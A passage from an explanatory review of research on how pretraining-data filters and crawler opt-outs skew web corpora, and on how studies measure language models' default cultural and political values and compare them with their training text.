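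The scores also had little to do with other standards of quality. They didn't differ between news outlets with high and low ratings for factual accuracy. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored below amateur fan fiction. For essays from an English proficiency exam, the question a candidate answered predicted the score far better than the examiner's mark did.

### Ten filters on ten million websites

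In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended the question beyond American teenagers. They collected 10.3 million websites that each had a page describing the site's creator. From these descriptions they extracted the site's topic, the creator's occupation and country, and whether the creator was a person or an organisation. They then ran ten filters, six for quality and four for language, on another page from each site.

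Topic again had the largest effect on most of the quality scores. Discarding the lowest-scoring tenth of pages under the GPT-3-style filter removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 23% of estate agents' pages. Keeping only the top tenth retained 38% of news correspondents' pages and 37% of game developers' pages. The Gopher rules removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion but 19% from sites about law. Fashion sites rely on pictures, but the rules assess only text, which on these sites is often a list of product names.

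Geography mattered most in language detection. The detector CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages were multilingual, while others contained names that the detector misclassified as another language. Asian sites had the lowest language scores even after the researchers controlled for topic. A business in Taiwan that publishes in English for foreign customers can drop out of an English corpus because it also provides a Chinese translation.

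Not all the results suggest that the filters favour privileged writers. The researchers expected organisations' pages to do better than individuals' because organisations have professional editors, but the Gopher rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. The researchers also found no significant link between a country's economic output and its pages' scores. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations did score lower on the learned quality filters, but the relationship was weak.

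### The classifiers now in use

More recent audits confirm the findings on dialect and style. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters on web text, and 13 gave lower scores to African American English than to the English associated with white Americans. They also estimated that African American English makes up 0.03% of documents in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, about one-thirtieth as much. Some of this drop must come from lists and lyrics that their dialect model mislabels as African American English. The filter's preference for textbook-like writing probably also contributes, since few people in any dialect write about their lives that way.

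Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested the effect of style by having a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. The mean score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the pages moved from rejection to acceptance. This is a better test of style than comparing two groups of authors, because the content stays roughly the same. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas, and science pages had among the highest scores both before and after rewriting.

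The original ratings are part of the problem. Human raters using the same instructions scored 100 pages an average of 0.77 points lower than the language model did. But the researchers chose pages on which rewriting made the most difference, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

The pattern for gender is different. The two quality classifiers that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women. The one trained on Reddit-linked pages removed 44.6% of the mentions of Western men and 33.1% of those of Western women, whereas C4's word list skewed the other way. Because the skew differs between filters, it has to be measured for each one rather than summarized as the removal of minorities. None of these newer audits breaks down the educational classifiers' decisions by country, so it is still unclear whether those classifiers disadvantage English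 pages from Asia.

### Accuracy and abuse

Developers filter because it improves results, at least on the usual tests. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained small models on portions of a web corpus selected with increasing strictness. Stricter selection generally raised accuracy on school science questions. Surprisingly, it also often made the models worse at predicting the text that the filter's classifier had been given as examples of "good" text.

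The explanation is in the score. If a document x has probability G(x) in the good sample and C(x) in the crawl, an ideal classifier gives it the score

G(x) / (G(x) + C(x)).

A document three times as likely in the good sample (G) as in the crawl (C) scores 3/4. The ranking depends on the ratio G/C, so a document scores well partly because it is unlike the rest of the web. This kind of filter is better at removing noise than at finding text that resembles its examples. That helps accuracy, but ordinary conversational writing may score poorly because it is common on the web.

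How well a filter scores depends partly on the tests used. In *SmolLM2* (2025), models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on exam-style questions, while models trained on DCLM's more conversational text did better on two tests of everyday common sense. Filters can also raise scores by favouring text that contains leaked test questions. *Gaperon* (2025) describes an experiment in which DCLM's classifier ranked every sample from two popular tests in the top 5% of web text. If a leaked question is in the crawl and the developer keeps only that top 5%, the question is about 20 times as likely to appear in training. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from training on the answers.

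Word lists and toxicity classifiers reduce abusive text, as intended, but quality classifiers do not. The quality classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages kept 55% of all sentences in Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples but 69.3% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful, so it raised the share of abusive text. Filters aimed at abuse also flag a lot of harmless text. Two students who reviewed 500 sentences for Stranisci and colleagues would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, although the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

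None of these accuracy tests measures whose customs or opinions a model treats as normal. Curation appears to leave the political direction of a corpus unchanged, but that doesn't show whether it changes the mix of dialects, occupations or countries. The evidence for filtering out noise is much stronger than the evidence for any particular choice of examples, and a developer could use a wider range of examples and still keep the filter.

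### Publishers that block crawlers

Some text never reaches the filters because its publisher keeps crawlers away. A website can post a file called robots.txt that specifies which pages named crawlers may visit. Compliance is voluntary, but the major AI crawlers generally follow it.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites and 9.1% of the misinformation sites disallowed at least one AI crawler. The share for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023.

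Blocking is even more common among the largest outlets. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI training* that 79% of nearly 100 leading British and American news sites barred at least one training crawler. According to Search Engine Journal's coverage of the same survey, 75% of the sites barred Common Crawl's crawler, 62% barred OpenAI's, and 46% barred the one that Google uses for Gemini. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a tracker from the news industry standards body IPTC, gives a lower figure for Common Crawl's crawler, 41.3%. Blocking is rarer outside the news. In *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), a survey by Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools, 64% of newspaper sites named an AI crawler to block, compared with 30% of retailers.

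In Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' data, 40% to 50% of reputable news sites and under 5% of misinformation sites completely barred Common Crawl's crawler. At those rates, if there were 100 sites of each kind, all the same size, the crawler would reach 50 to 60 reputable sites and at least 95 misinformation sites before any filter ran. Such opt-outs can change the share of state media in the same way.

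The shift is gradual and affects recent events most, because a new block doesn't remove articles from older snapshots, and a corpus like FineWeb draws on dozens of snapshots. A quality classifier may not correct the shift, since the GPT-3-style filter gave reliable and unreliable news outlets the same range of scores.

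## Measuring a model's default values

An audit of the training text can show which views a model had the chance to learn, but not which ones it expresses by default. Researchers identify those by questioning the model, mostly with surveys that social scientists wrote for people. Thousands of people have already answered these surveys, so researchers can compare the model's answers with theirs.

### The instruments

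Researchers most often measure a model's default values with questions from opinion polls. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a test built from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. The test includes the answers of 60 groups, such as Democrats and people over 65. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to other countries. Its test, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,203 questions from Pew's international polls and 353 from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family, work and politics. Other researchers use ten questions from the same family of surveys to place a model on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which plots countries on two axes, one from "survival"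 to "self-expression" values and the other from traditional to secular values.

Moral foundations questionnaires come from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, who sort moral intuitions into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. In some questionnaires, respondents rate how well a general statement describes them. In others, they read about an act, such as an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year, and rate how wrong it is.

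Voting advice tools compare a voter's answers to policy statements with the answers parties have given. Before Germany's 2025 election, *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) gave several models the 38 statements from the best-known German tool, five times each. On average, the models agreed with left and centre-left parties more than 75% of the time and with the right-wing AfD 28% of the time. These figures show how closely a model agrees with each party, but not how its views compare with those of voters. *Beyond prompt brittleness* (2024) uses 239 such statements, with paraphrased and negated versions to check whether a model's answers are consistent. Many studies also use the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 propositions that scores people from left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian, although critics doubt its theoretical basis.

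All of these can be given as multiple-choice questions, which people rarely ask a chatbot. Researchers can instead let the model write freely and have a judge, usually another language model, score the text. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), three leading models responded to ten personal dilemmas, and a judge scored 840 answers on a scale from individualist to collectivist. A judge can make errors, so researchers need to check its scores by hand. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues checked 200 answers this way in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), and their judge matched the human labels for 99% of one model's answers and 100% of the other's.

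### Comparing a model with a country

For each question q, the researcher needs two distributions over the answer options. The country's distribution, P_c, is the share of respondents who chose each option, preferably weighted so that the sample resembles the population. The model's distribution, P_m, is the probability it gives each option or, if the company hides those probabilities, the share of repeated runs in which it chose that option. The similarity over n questions is then

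S(m, c) = (1/n) Σ [1 − D(P_m(q), P_c(q))]

where D is a distance between 0 (identical) and 1 (as different as possible). Durmus and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. Santurkar and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move along the answer scale to turn one distribution into the other, divided by the length of the scale.

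With only two options, the Wasserstein distance is just the difference between two percentages. One question in GlobalOpinionQA asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it. If everyone else chose democracy, the similarities are

United States: 1 − |0.0135 − 0.412| = 0.60

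Russia: 1 − |0.0135 − 0.8308| = 0.18

The Jensen-Shannon distance, with logarithms to base 2, gives 0.55 and 0.22, so the order is the same. The choice of distance matters more on scales with more answer options. Suppose everyone in a country answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always answers "a fair amount" and one that always answers "not at all" both score 0 with Jensen-Shannon. Wasserstein more sensibly gives them 0.67 and 0.

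The example also shows that a model can be "most similar to the United States" and still match American opinion poorly. The model was closer to Americans than to Russians, but it almost never gave an answer that two in five Americans chose. On a two-option question, a model that always picks the majority's answer can't score higher than the majority's share. A low score may therefore reflect excessive certainty as well as a different opinion.

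### What newer models show

Durmus and colleagues found in 2023 that their model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. That model is now several generations old, but newer models' answers still lean Western.

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested ten Chinese and ten American models, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Claude Opus 4. They gave the models a 36-item moral foundations questionnaire and 19 World Values Survey questions on whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable, and repeated each survey 20 times. Every model they could score was closer to American respondents than to Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey questions, this lean was only about a tenth smaller in Chinese models than in American ones.

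Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, found a similar pattern on the Inglehart-Welzel map. All ten of the models they could place, four of them Chinese, fell in the self-expression half. They argue that this counts against training data as the explanation, since models trained heavily on Chinese text lean the same way. But they asked every question in English, and a Chinese company's model may also have learned from much English text. The result rules out a simple link between a model's values and its maker's country, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the makeup of its training text.

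In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 World Values Survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and compared the answers with those of respondents in 13 countries. When the prompt was in English and named no country, the average distance was between 0.31 and 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of that distance may come from comparing a single answer with a whole population's spread of answers, rather than from a difference in values. If a country splits 70 to 30 on a yes-or-no question, even the closest single answer is 0.3 away.

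The models' default answers also didn't reflect all that the models had learned about other countries. When Wedgwood and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to predict how a person from the country would answer, its distance fell from 0.343 to 0.270. Merely telling it that the user came from that country reduced the distance to 0.336.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* judged the advice models gave on dilemmas and compared it with World Values Survey data. The advice was more individualist than the survey data by 0.76 points on average and by 1.85 for Nigeria. For Japan it was more collectivist by 0.43, apparently because the models followed an old stereotype of the country. Some prompts named the country, so these figures reflect both the models' default values and how the models adjust when told the country.

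A model whose values are closer to Americans' than to Chinese people's can still differ from the average American. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models from six companies to rate 116 moral violations from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"), and compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans from a study published in 2015. The models ranked the violations in roughly the same order as the Americans did. On average, though, they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently, a pattern typical of American liberals. The difference was largest for loyalty.

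For almost every company, the larger and newer models were further from the human average than the smaller and older ones, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain the gap. Kirgis suggests that the loyalty scenarios may often set loyalty against honesty, which companies train for directly, and notes that the study's design can't show which stage of training is responsible. The survey also used a single sample of Americans from a decade earlier, so some of the gap may come from changes in public opinion since then.

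### Forced choices, wording and refusals

Any of these numbers can change depending on how a researcher asks the questions. Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the 62 Political Compass propositions with the usual four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", but did not require them to choose one. Four models never chose an option, and even the most compliant model gave no choice about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 replies that gave no choice, 95 included a statement that the model could not hold an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides. In most earlier studies, researchers had instructed the models to choose, and so recorded positions that many of the models would not have taken by default.

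The researchers then asked two of the models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, to write blog posts and opinion pieces that took a clear stance on the same propositions. On about a third of the propositions, a model that had mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format mostly disagreed in its essays. No proposition changed from disagreement to agreement. This suggests that the multiple-choice format pushed the models towards agreeing. If so, a questionnaire with mostly right-wing statements would make them look more right-wing than one with mostly left-wing statements.

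Small changes to a prompt's wording or format can also shift a model's answers. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a proposition, its position moved further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart. Nguyen and Ahmad changed only the tone of the instructions, from neutral to friendly or combative, and one model moved 2.4 units on the cultural map, about the distance between some countries. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reversed the order of the options and switched between numbers and full text. The answers often changed by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries on the same questions.

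A model can give different answers to the same prompt. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), more than half of the subjective questions got inconsistent answers over five runs at a temperature of 0.2, while answers to mathematics problems stayed stable. Setting the temperature to zero mostly hides this variation.

Refusals can remove the questions that separate cultures. In Nguyen and Ahmad's test, Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer about homosexuality and abortion under all 30 versions of the prompt, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused to answer about national pride. As a result, neither could be placed on the map. Haslett and colleagues had to drop five of their 20 models from the main World Values Survey comparison because of refusals. Rewording a question to get around a refusal can make the results less reliable. When Nguyen and Ahmad changed "How important is God" to a question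 about "the role of God" for this purpose, it became the least reliable item in the survey. After they restored the original wording, it was the sixth least reliable of the ten.

Some prompts also ask for something other than a default. Nguyen and Ahmad's instructions began by telling the model that it was human. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models answered as a "typical person" and landed among the Catholic countries of Europe. Such answers may describe the model's picture of an ordinary person rather than what it would tell a user. Two studies of steerability found that roles can change answers a great deal. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, gave 12 models a moral profile that either endorsed or rejected authority. Compared with the rejecting profile, the endorsing one moved the models an average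 of 6.8 points towards the authoritarian end of the Political Compass. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, tried 200,000 invented personas and found that the largest models could reach up to 49% of the chart.

### Base models and divided countries

Base models are the most useful for tracing a default to the corpus, but they may respond to a survey question with another question instead of an answer. Santurkar and colleagues avoided this by reading the probability of each answer letter as the next token, ignoring all other continuations, and rescaling the results to add up to one. The method works on any model whose probabilities are available, but it can mislead if the letters together have only a small share of the probability, because the rescaled figures then describe answers the model would hardly ever produce. Smaller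 models may also favour a letter because of its position. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) found this bias in most of the small models they tested.

Comparing a model with a national average can hide disagreement within the country. If half the people in a country answer 1 on a four-point scale and half answer 4, the average is 2.5. A model that answers 2 half the time and 3 the other half matches that average exactly, even though nobody in the country gave either answer. The Wasserstein score in this example would be 0.67, which at least shows a difference, but the Inglehart-Welzel map uses averages and would miss it.

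Haslett and colleagues found this problem on the moral foundations questionnaire. The average Chinese answer was slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese respondents, probably because the Chinese respondents differed more from one another. The same effect could therefore explain some of the models' closeness to Americans on that questionnaire, but the researchers found that every model leaned towards the Americans substantially more than the Chinese average did.

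### The same question in a different task

People usually see a model's values while it does a task for them, such as drafting a post or an essay. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether the task changes those values. They had five models make more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options, either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on questions such as which had "better vibes" or which was more democratic.

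Changing the task significantly changed the choices in 37% of the comparisons between two tasks. To see whether this was ordinary noise, the researchers repeated the test on Llama 3.3 70B with paraphrased prompts and different temperatures. Paraphrasing produced a significant change in 10% of comparisons, and changing the temperature did so in 5%. All five models ranked poorer countries higher than usual when writing a video script, and richer countries higher than usual when the prompt named no task. Most studies use a prompt that names no task, so their results may not be typical of what models choose in other contexts.

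In a second experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, such as saving a life in a particular region, receiving money or preventing a nuclear war. The overall ranking hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. The implied exchange rate between two outcomes, such as how much money equals one life, also varied by task. The highest of five estimates was typically 2.47 times the lowest. Because this ratio compares the extremes, chance alone would push it above 1. The typical ratio between any two tasks was 1.55.

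This is roughly what the weighted sum over kinds of source would predict, since a request for a Reddit post makes forum text more relevant. But the experiment doesn't establish that mechanism, because the models may instead be adjusting to what they infer the user wants.

### Whether there are stable values to measure

Khan and colleagues go further. They argue that survey studies rely on the assumptions that a model's cultural leaning stays the same when the format changes, that its leaning on a few issues predicts its leaning on others, and that prompts can reliably make it adopt a culture's outlook. None of these assumptions held in their tests. They also found that the main results of an earlier forced-choice study did not hold up once a model could answer that it was indifferent. On this view, a model's "values" are largely a product of the questionnaire, and the model may have no underlying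 values for its training text to explain.

In the best-known reply, Moore and colleagues wrote roughly 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, including paraphrases and translations. They then measured how much each model's answers varied. Large models were at least as consistent as the 165 human participants. Both people and post-trained models were less consistent about euthanasia than about women's rights. Base models were more consistent than post-trained ones, which is encouraging for tracing default values to pretraining.

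The comparison with people favors the models more than it appears to, because Moore and colleagues measured changes in a model's probabilities but counted a person's answer as either 0% or 100%. A person who changes from yes to no scores as completely inconsistent, but a model whose probability of supporting euthanasia falls from 55% to 45% scores as almost perfectly consistent, even though its most likely answer has also reversed. A base model that stayed near 50% on every question would score as very consistent too.

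Still, the two sides conflict less than they seem to. GPT-3.5's position shifted a lot under Röttger and colleagues' paraphrases but stayed in the libertarian left. Trhlik and colleagues' models kept their broad ranking of outcomes in every task, and the Western lean has appeared on several instruments. The general direction of a model's values appears stable enough to explain, but the model's exact position usually isn't. Claiming that a model is "closest to Denmark" therefore takes far more evidence than claiming that it is more secular than most countries.

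Nguyen and Ahmad divided the noise in each model's answers by the spread between models. Noise was larger than the spread in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, or 42%, and they recommend leaving such combinations out of any cultural interpretation. The ratio is a good test of whether two models differ. But it also rises when all the models give similar answers, which makes it a poor test of whether models as a group differ from people. A researcher who followed the recommendation could therefore discard a bias that every model shares.

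### A minimum protocol

Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the ways people use them, varying the prompts extensively and limiting claims to the settings tested. Nguyen and Ahmad add that researchers should fix their instructions in advance and publish the uncertainty around every position. Together with the failures above, this suggests the following minimum for anyone who wants to compare a model with its corpus:

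1. Use questions that a representative sample of people has answered, and keep the survey's wording as one of the versions.
2. Name no country, person or role in the prompt. Run any test with personas separately.
3. Ask each question on its own and within several ordinary tasks, such as giving advice or drafting an article.
4. Use at least ten paraphrases, reverse the order of the options, include statements that lean each way, and repeat every prompt at least five times at the temperature users normally get.
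5. Allow neutral answers, and report them and refusals as results. If a forced-choice version is necessary, report it separately.
6. For base models, read the probabilities of the answer options, rotate the letters, and report how much probability the options have in total. Use the same method on the post-trained version when comparing the two.
7. For written answers, have people label a sample of about 200 to check the judge.
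8. Compare whole distributions, not averages, and show the gap between model and country next to the gaps between groups within that country.
9. Record the model's version and the date, because companies can update a model without notice.

Combining 100 questions, five tasks, ten paraphrases, two orders and five runs gives 50,000 short answers per model. Trhlik and colleagues collected more than four times as many from each of their models.

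## Comparing the politics of the corpus with the politics of the model

Researchers have compared training text with model answers more directly on politics than on any other subject. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) estimated where several corpora stand on eight policy issues and asked models trained on them about the same issues. The latest version of the paper reports an average correlation of 0.88 between the corpora's positions and the models' answers, which is high but easier to reach than it looks.

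The researchers chose three models whose training text is public and overlaps as little as possible: Falcon2-11B, trained on RefinedWeb; Pythia-12B, trained on The Pile; and AI2's OLMo 3 7B. AI2 publishes the text for every stage of OLMo 3's training: Dolma3 for most of pretraining, the more heavily filtered Dolmino3 for the final part, and two post-training sets, SFT3 (example answers) and DPO3 (pairs of better and worse answers).

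### Left, right and neutral documents

Classifying 100,000 documents took about a day on one large graphics processor, so the researchers worked from samples. They used reservoir sampling, which draws a uniform random sample in a single pass. The program keeps the first N documents, and then each later document, number i, has probability N/i of replacing a random one of those kept. The samples from RefinedWeb and The Pile had 200,000 documents each. Chance has little effect at this size. A sample of 100,000 documents from an earlier version of Dolma was 4.1% left-leaning, and one of 200,000 was 4.3%.

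Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, then labelled each document left, right or neutral. They were instructed to treat Democratic or progressive views as "left" and Republican or conservative views as "right", and to look at partisan vocabulary (such as "death tax" versus "estate tax"), the positions taken and the arguments left out. If one model chose neutral and the other chose left or right, the document got the left or right label. If one chose left and the other chose right, the document got Gemma's label.

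In Dolma3, 3.84% of documents leaned left and 2.17% leaned right, a ratio of 1.77. The ratio ranged from 1.66 to 2.55 across the pretraining corpora. It was much higher in the post-training sets, at 6.29 in SFT3 and 4.47 in DPO3, although only 2.46% of their documents leaned either way, compared with 5.4% in pretraining. An earlier version of the paper, which used a different labelling model and OLMo 2's corpora, put the ratios between 2.3 and 12, so the direction of the skew is better established than its size.

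The labelling models make many mistakes, and they miss left-leaning articles more often than right-leaning ones. Ceron and colleagues tested them on 2,923 American news articles that people had labelled. Qwen recognised 72.7% of the right-leaning articles but only 50.6% of the left-leaning ones, and Gemma's results were similar. This makes the measured left-to-right ratio too low. If Qwen missed documents in Dolma3 at the same rates, correcting for this would raise the ratio from 1.77 to 1.77 × 0.727 / 0.506, or about 2.5.

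False labels on neutral documents complicate that correction. Qwen assigned a side to about 10% of the neutral news articles. At that rate, Dolma3 would have more false labels than it has labels in total, since only 6% of its documents are labelled. The real rate must be far lower, because most neutral documents have nothing to do with politics. Among 30,000 neutral documents grouped by topic, the largest groups were casual conversation, Python programming and arithmetic, and only 658 documents were about government and elections. But even a 1% rate would make about a sixth of Dolma3's labels false, which could shift the ratio either way.

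Left- and right-leaning documents share many of the most common topics, including the federal government, climate protection and relations with China. Left-leaning documents give more space to racial and sexual minorities, gender equality, renewable energy and affordable housing, while right-leaning ones give more to taxation, markets, Christianity, gun laws and abortion laws.

Left- and right-leaning text also tends to come from different kinds of source. In the OLMo 2 corpora, The Guardian and HuffPost supplied the most left-leaning text, while right-leaning text came more often from blogs and online communities. Among the largest sources in the main corpus, established news outlets accounted for 11% of left-leaning documents and 7% of right-leaning ones. In the more heavily filtered set used at the end of pretraining, the figures were 14% and 1%. The difference in sources could affect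 a model's answers separately from the amount of text on each side. If an answer is a weighted sum over kinds of source, asking for a measured, well-edited reply should shift weight from blogs to newspapers, and so favour whichever side has more newspapers in the corpus.

### Eight policies, scored twice

A document can lean left without mentioning immigration, so the researchers also had a language model judge whether each left- or right-leaning document supported or opposed each of eight policies. A corpus's score on a policy is

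(supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

which runs from −1, if every document with a position is opposed, to 1, if every one is in favour. The published counts for RefinedWeb give these scores:

| Policy | Support counts as | Supporting | Opposing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | left | 839 | 217 | 0.59 |
| Liberal society (civil rights, minority protections) | left | 2,044 | 641 | 0.52 |
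| Expanded social welfare state | left | 658 | 310 | 0.36 |
| Open foreign policy (alliances, trade) | left | 475 | 307 | 0.21 |
| Restrictive migration policy | right | 234 | 280 | −0.09 |
| Law and order | right | 705 | 919 | −0.13 |
| Restrictive financial policy (spending cuts) | right | 287 | 689 | −0.41 |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets, deregulation) | right | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 |

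For the models, the researchers used the 239 statements from voting advice tools that *Beyond prompt brittleness* had assembled. They collected 2,160 answers to each statement from each model, or 516,240 answers per model. A model's score on a policy is likewise the balance of supporting over opposing answers. Agreeing with a statement that runs against the policy counts as opposition.

The models generally favoured the four policies classed as left-wing and opposed free-market policy, spending cuts and limits on migration. Most had little preference on law and order. Pythia was the exception, with no statistically significant position on four of the eight issues and a slight preference for restricting migration.

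The correlation between model and corpus was 0.92 for OLMo 3's base model and Dolma3, 0.88 for Falcon and RefinedWeb, and 0.66 for Pythia and The Pile. The Pythia result was not statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to the model's many invalid answers, a common problem with base models.

### Reading a correlation of 0.88

Each correlation is calculated from eight points, one per policy, so the margins of error are wide. The 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98 for Falcon and from −0.09 to 0.93 for Pythia. The average of 0.88 covers only three model families, because five of its seven pairs involve versions of OLMo 3.

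The wording of the policies raises the correlation further. Support counts as left for four of them and as right for the other four, so a corpus or model that leans left on all eight scores above zero on the first four and below zero on the rest. Two sets of scores with that pattern will correlate strongly even if they differ considerably on individual issues. For example, a model that leaned left by exactly the same amount on all eight policies would show no sign of having learned which issues matter more in its corpus, but its scores would still have a correlation of 0.91 with the RefinedWeb scores in the table, slightly higher than Falcon's. The correlation is therefore good evidence that the corpus and model lean the same way overall, but weak evidence that they match issue by issue.

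A high correlation between a model and its pretraining corpus is even weaker as evidence about that particular corpus. The pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, and RefinedWeb and The Pile at 0.997. Falcon was trained on RefinedWeb, but given those figures, its correlation with The Pile would have to lie between about 0.84 and 0.91, so an auditor could not tell from the correlations which of the two corpora it was trained on. The corpora's shared political leaning is the most serious limit on comparing them with models, because anything that tends to make a model lean left, whether its own pretraining text, post-training or the wording of the questions, would produce a high correlation with every one of them.

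Some evidence suggests a closer match. Ceron and colleagues point out that law and order has the weakest signal both in most of the training text and in most models' answers, which a uniform lean to the left would not explain. But the counts for RefinedWeb and The Pile are even more evenly balanced on migration than on law and order, yet every model except Pythia opposed restricting migration.

A better test would compare models on issues where their training corpora differ. RefinedWeb and The Pile, the least curated of the four corpora, differ significantly from both Dolma3 and Dolmino3 in how strongly they lean politically on foreign policy and free markets. Curation seems to change how strongly a corpus leans on some issues, but not which way it leans. If pretraining text sets a model's position, Falcon and OLMo 3 should differ on those two issues in the same way as their corpora. With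 so few models, though, a match could easily be due to chance.

The figures for OLMo 3's later stages are consistent with a lean that begins in pretraining. Its base model already leaned in the same direction as the finished assistant. SFT3 has a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining corpora on five of the eight policies, and DPO3 on three. The correlation between text and model rose from 0.91 for Dolmino3 and the base model to 0.96 for SFT3 and the model trained on it, but with eight data points a rise of that size could be chance. These figures also cover only one model family. In *It's the humans, not the data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven base models with their post-trained versions and attributed geopolitical bias to post-training instead.

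### Language models as judges of political text

Language models did the labelling, and they were trained on corpora much like the ones they labelled, so any political lean they picked up in training could distort the counts. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) repeated with language models an experiment first run on human coders, and found that the name of a party also affected how the models rated a political statement. The models were biased about centre-left and centre-right parties as well as extreme ones, while the human coders had been biased only about extreme parties.

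The most likely bias in the count of left and right documents would understate the finding. A labelling model that treated progressive assumptions as the default would mark left-leaning text as neutral, which is the error the news test revealed. The effect on the policy scores is harder to guess, since a model could err in one direction on documents about policing and in the other on documents about welfare.

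The main safeguard is a comparison with labels that two people gave to 200 documents from Dolma on all eight policies. Against these labels, Qwen3.6-27B, one of the language models tested, had an average precision of 0.77 and recall of 0.88. Precision was lowest for law and order, at 0.69. The check is weak for any single policy, because only 11 to 40 of the 200 documents were in favour of it and 8 to 28 were against it. One of the two annotators, an author of the paper, also settled the disagreements.

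The researchers also responded by checking which news outlets the documents came from. They took 94 of the most visited American news sites and called an outlet left-leaning if people had labelled more of its articles left than right. Left-leaning outlets supplied 85.9% of the matched documents in RefinedWeb, 84.6% in Dolma3 and 79.9% in Dolmino3.

This adds less than it appears to. Of the 94 outlets, 74 count as left-leaning, so the share would be 79% even if every outlet had supplied the same number of documents. The count also covers only documents that the language models had marked as left or right, so it isn't fully independent of those models. It does suggest that large American news sites, as human readers judge them, contribute to the skew, but it provides little evidence about the blogs that supply much of the political text.

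### Thirty-two Supreme Court cases

Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, added a comparison with public opinion, which Ceron and colleagues lacked. They used a survey of at least 1,500 Americans per question about 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. One question was whether states could ban religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Court sided with the churches, and 53.6% of respondents agreed, including 77.4% of Republicans and 29.0% of Democrats.

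The researchers asked eight post-trained models each question 30 times, using six versions of the prompt. They then searched five corpora for documents containing keywords for the case, such as "lethal injection" and the names of the parties, and had Llama 3 70B rate each document's support for the ruling from 1 to 5. For the case on religious gatherings, 96 documents from Dolma averaged 3.57, somewhat in favour of the ruling. On a small sample, Llama's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a human annotator's, compared with 0.76 between two human annotators.

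Two versions of the first OLMo model correlated with Dolma, their training corpus, at 0.63 and 0.57. These correlations are lower than Ceron and colleagues', but they are based on four times as many data points and concern specific rulings rather than broad policies. Most of the models had no significant correlation with any group of respondents.

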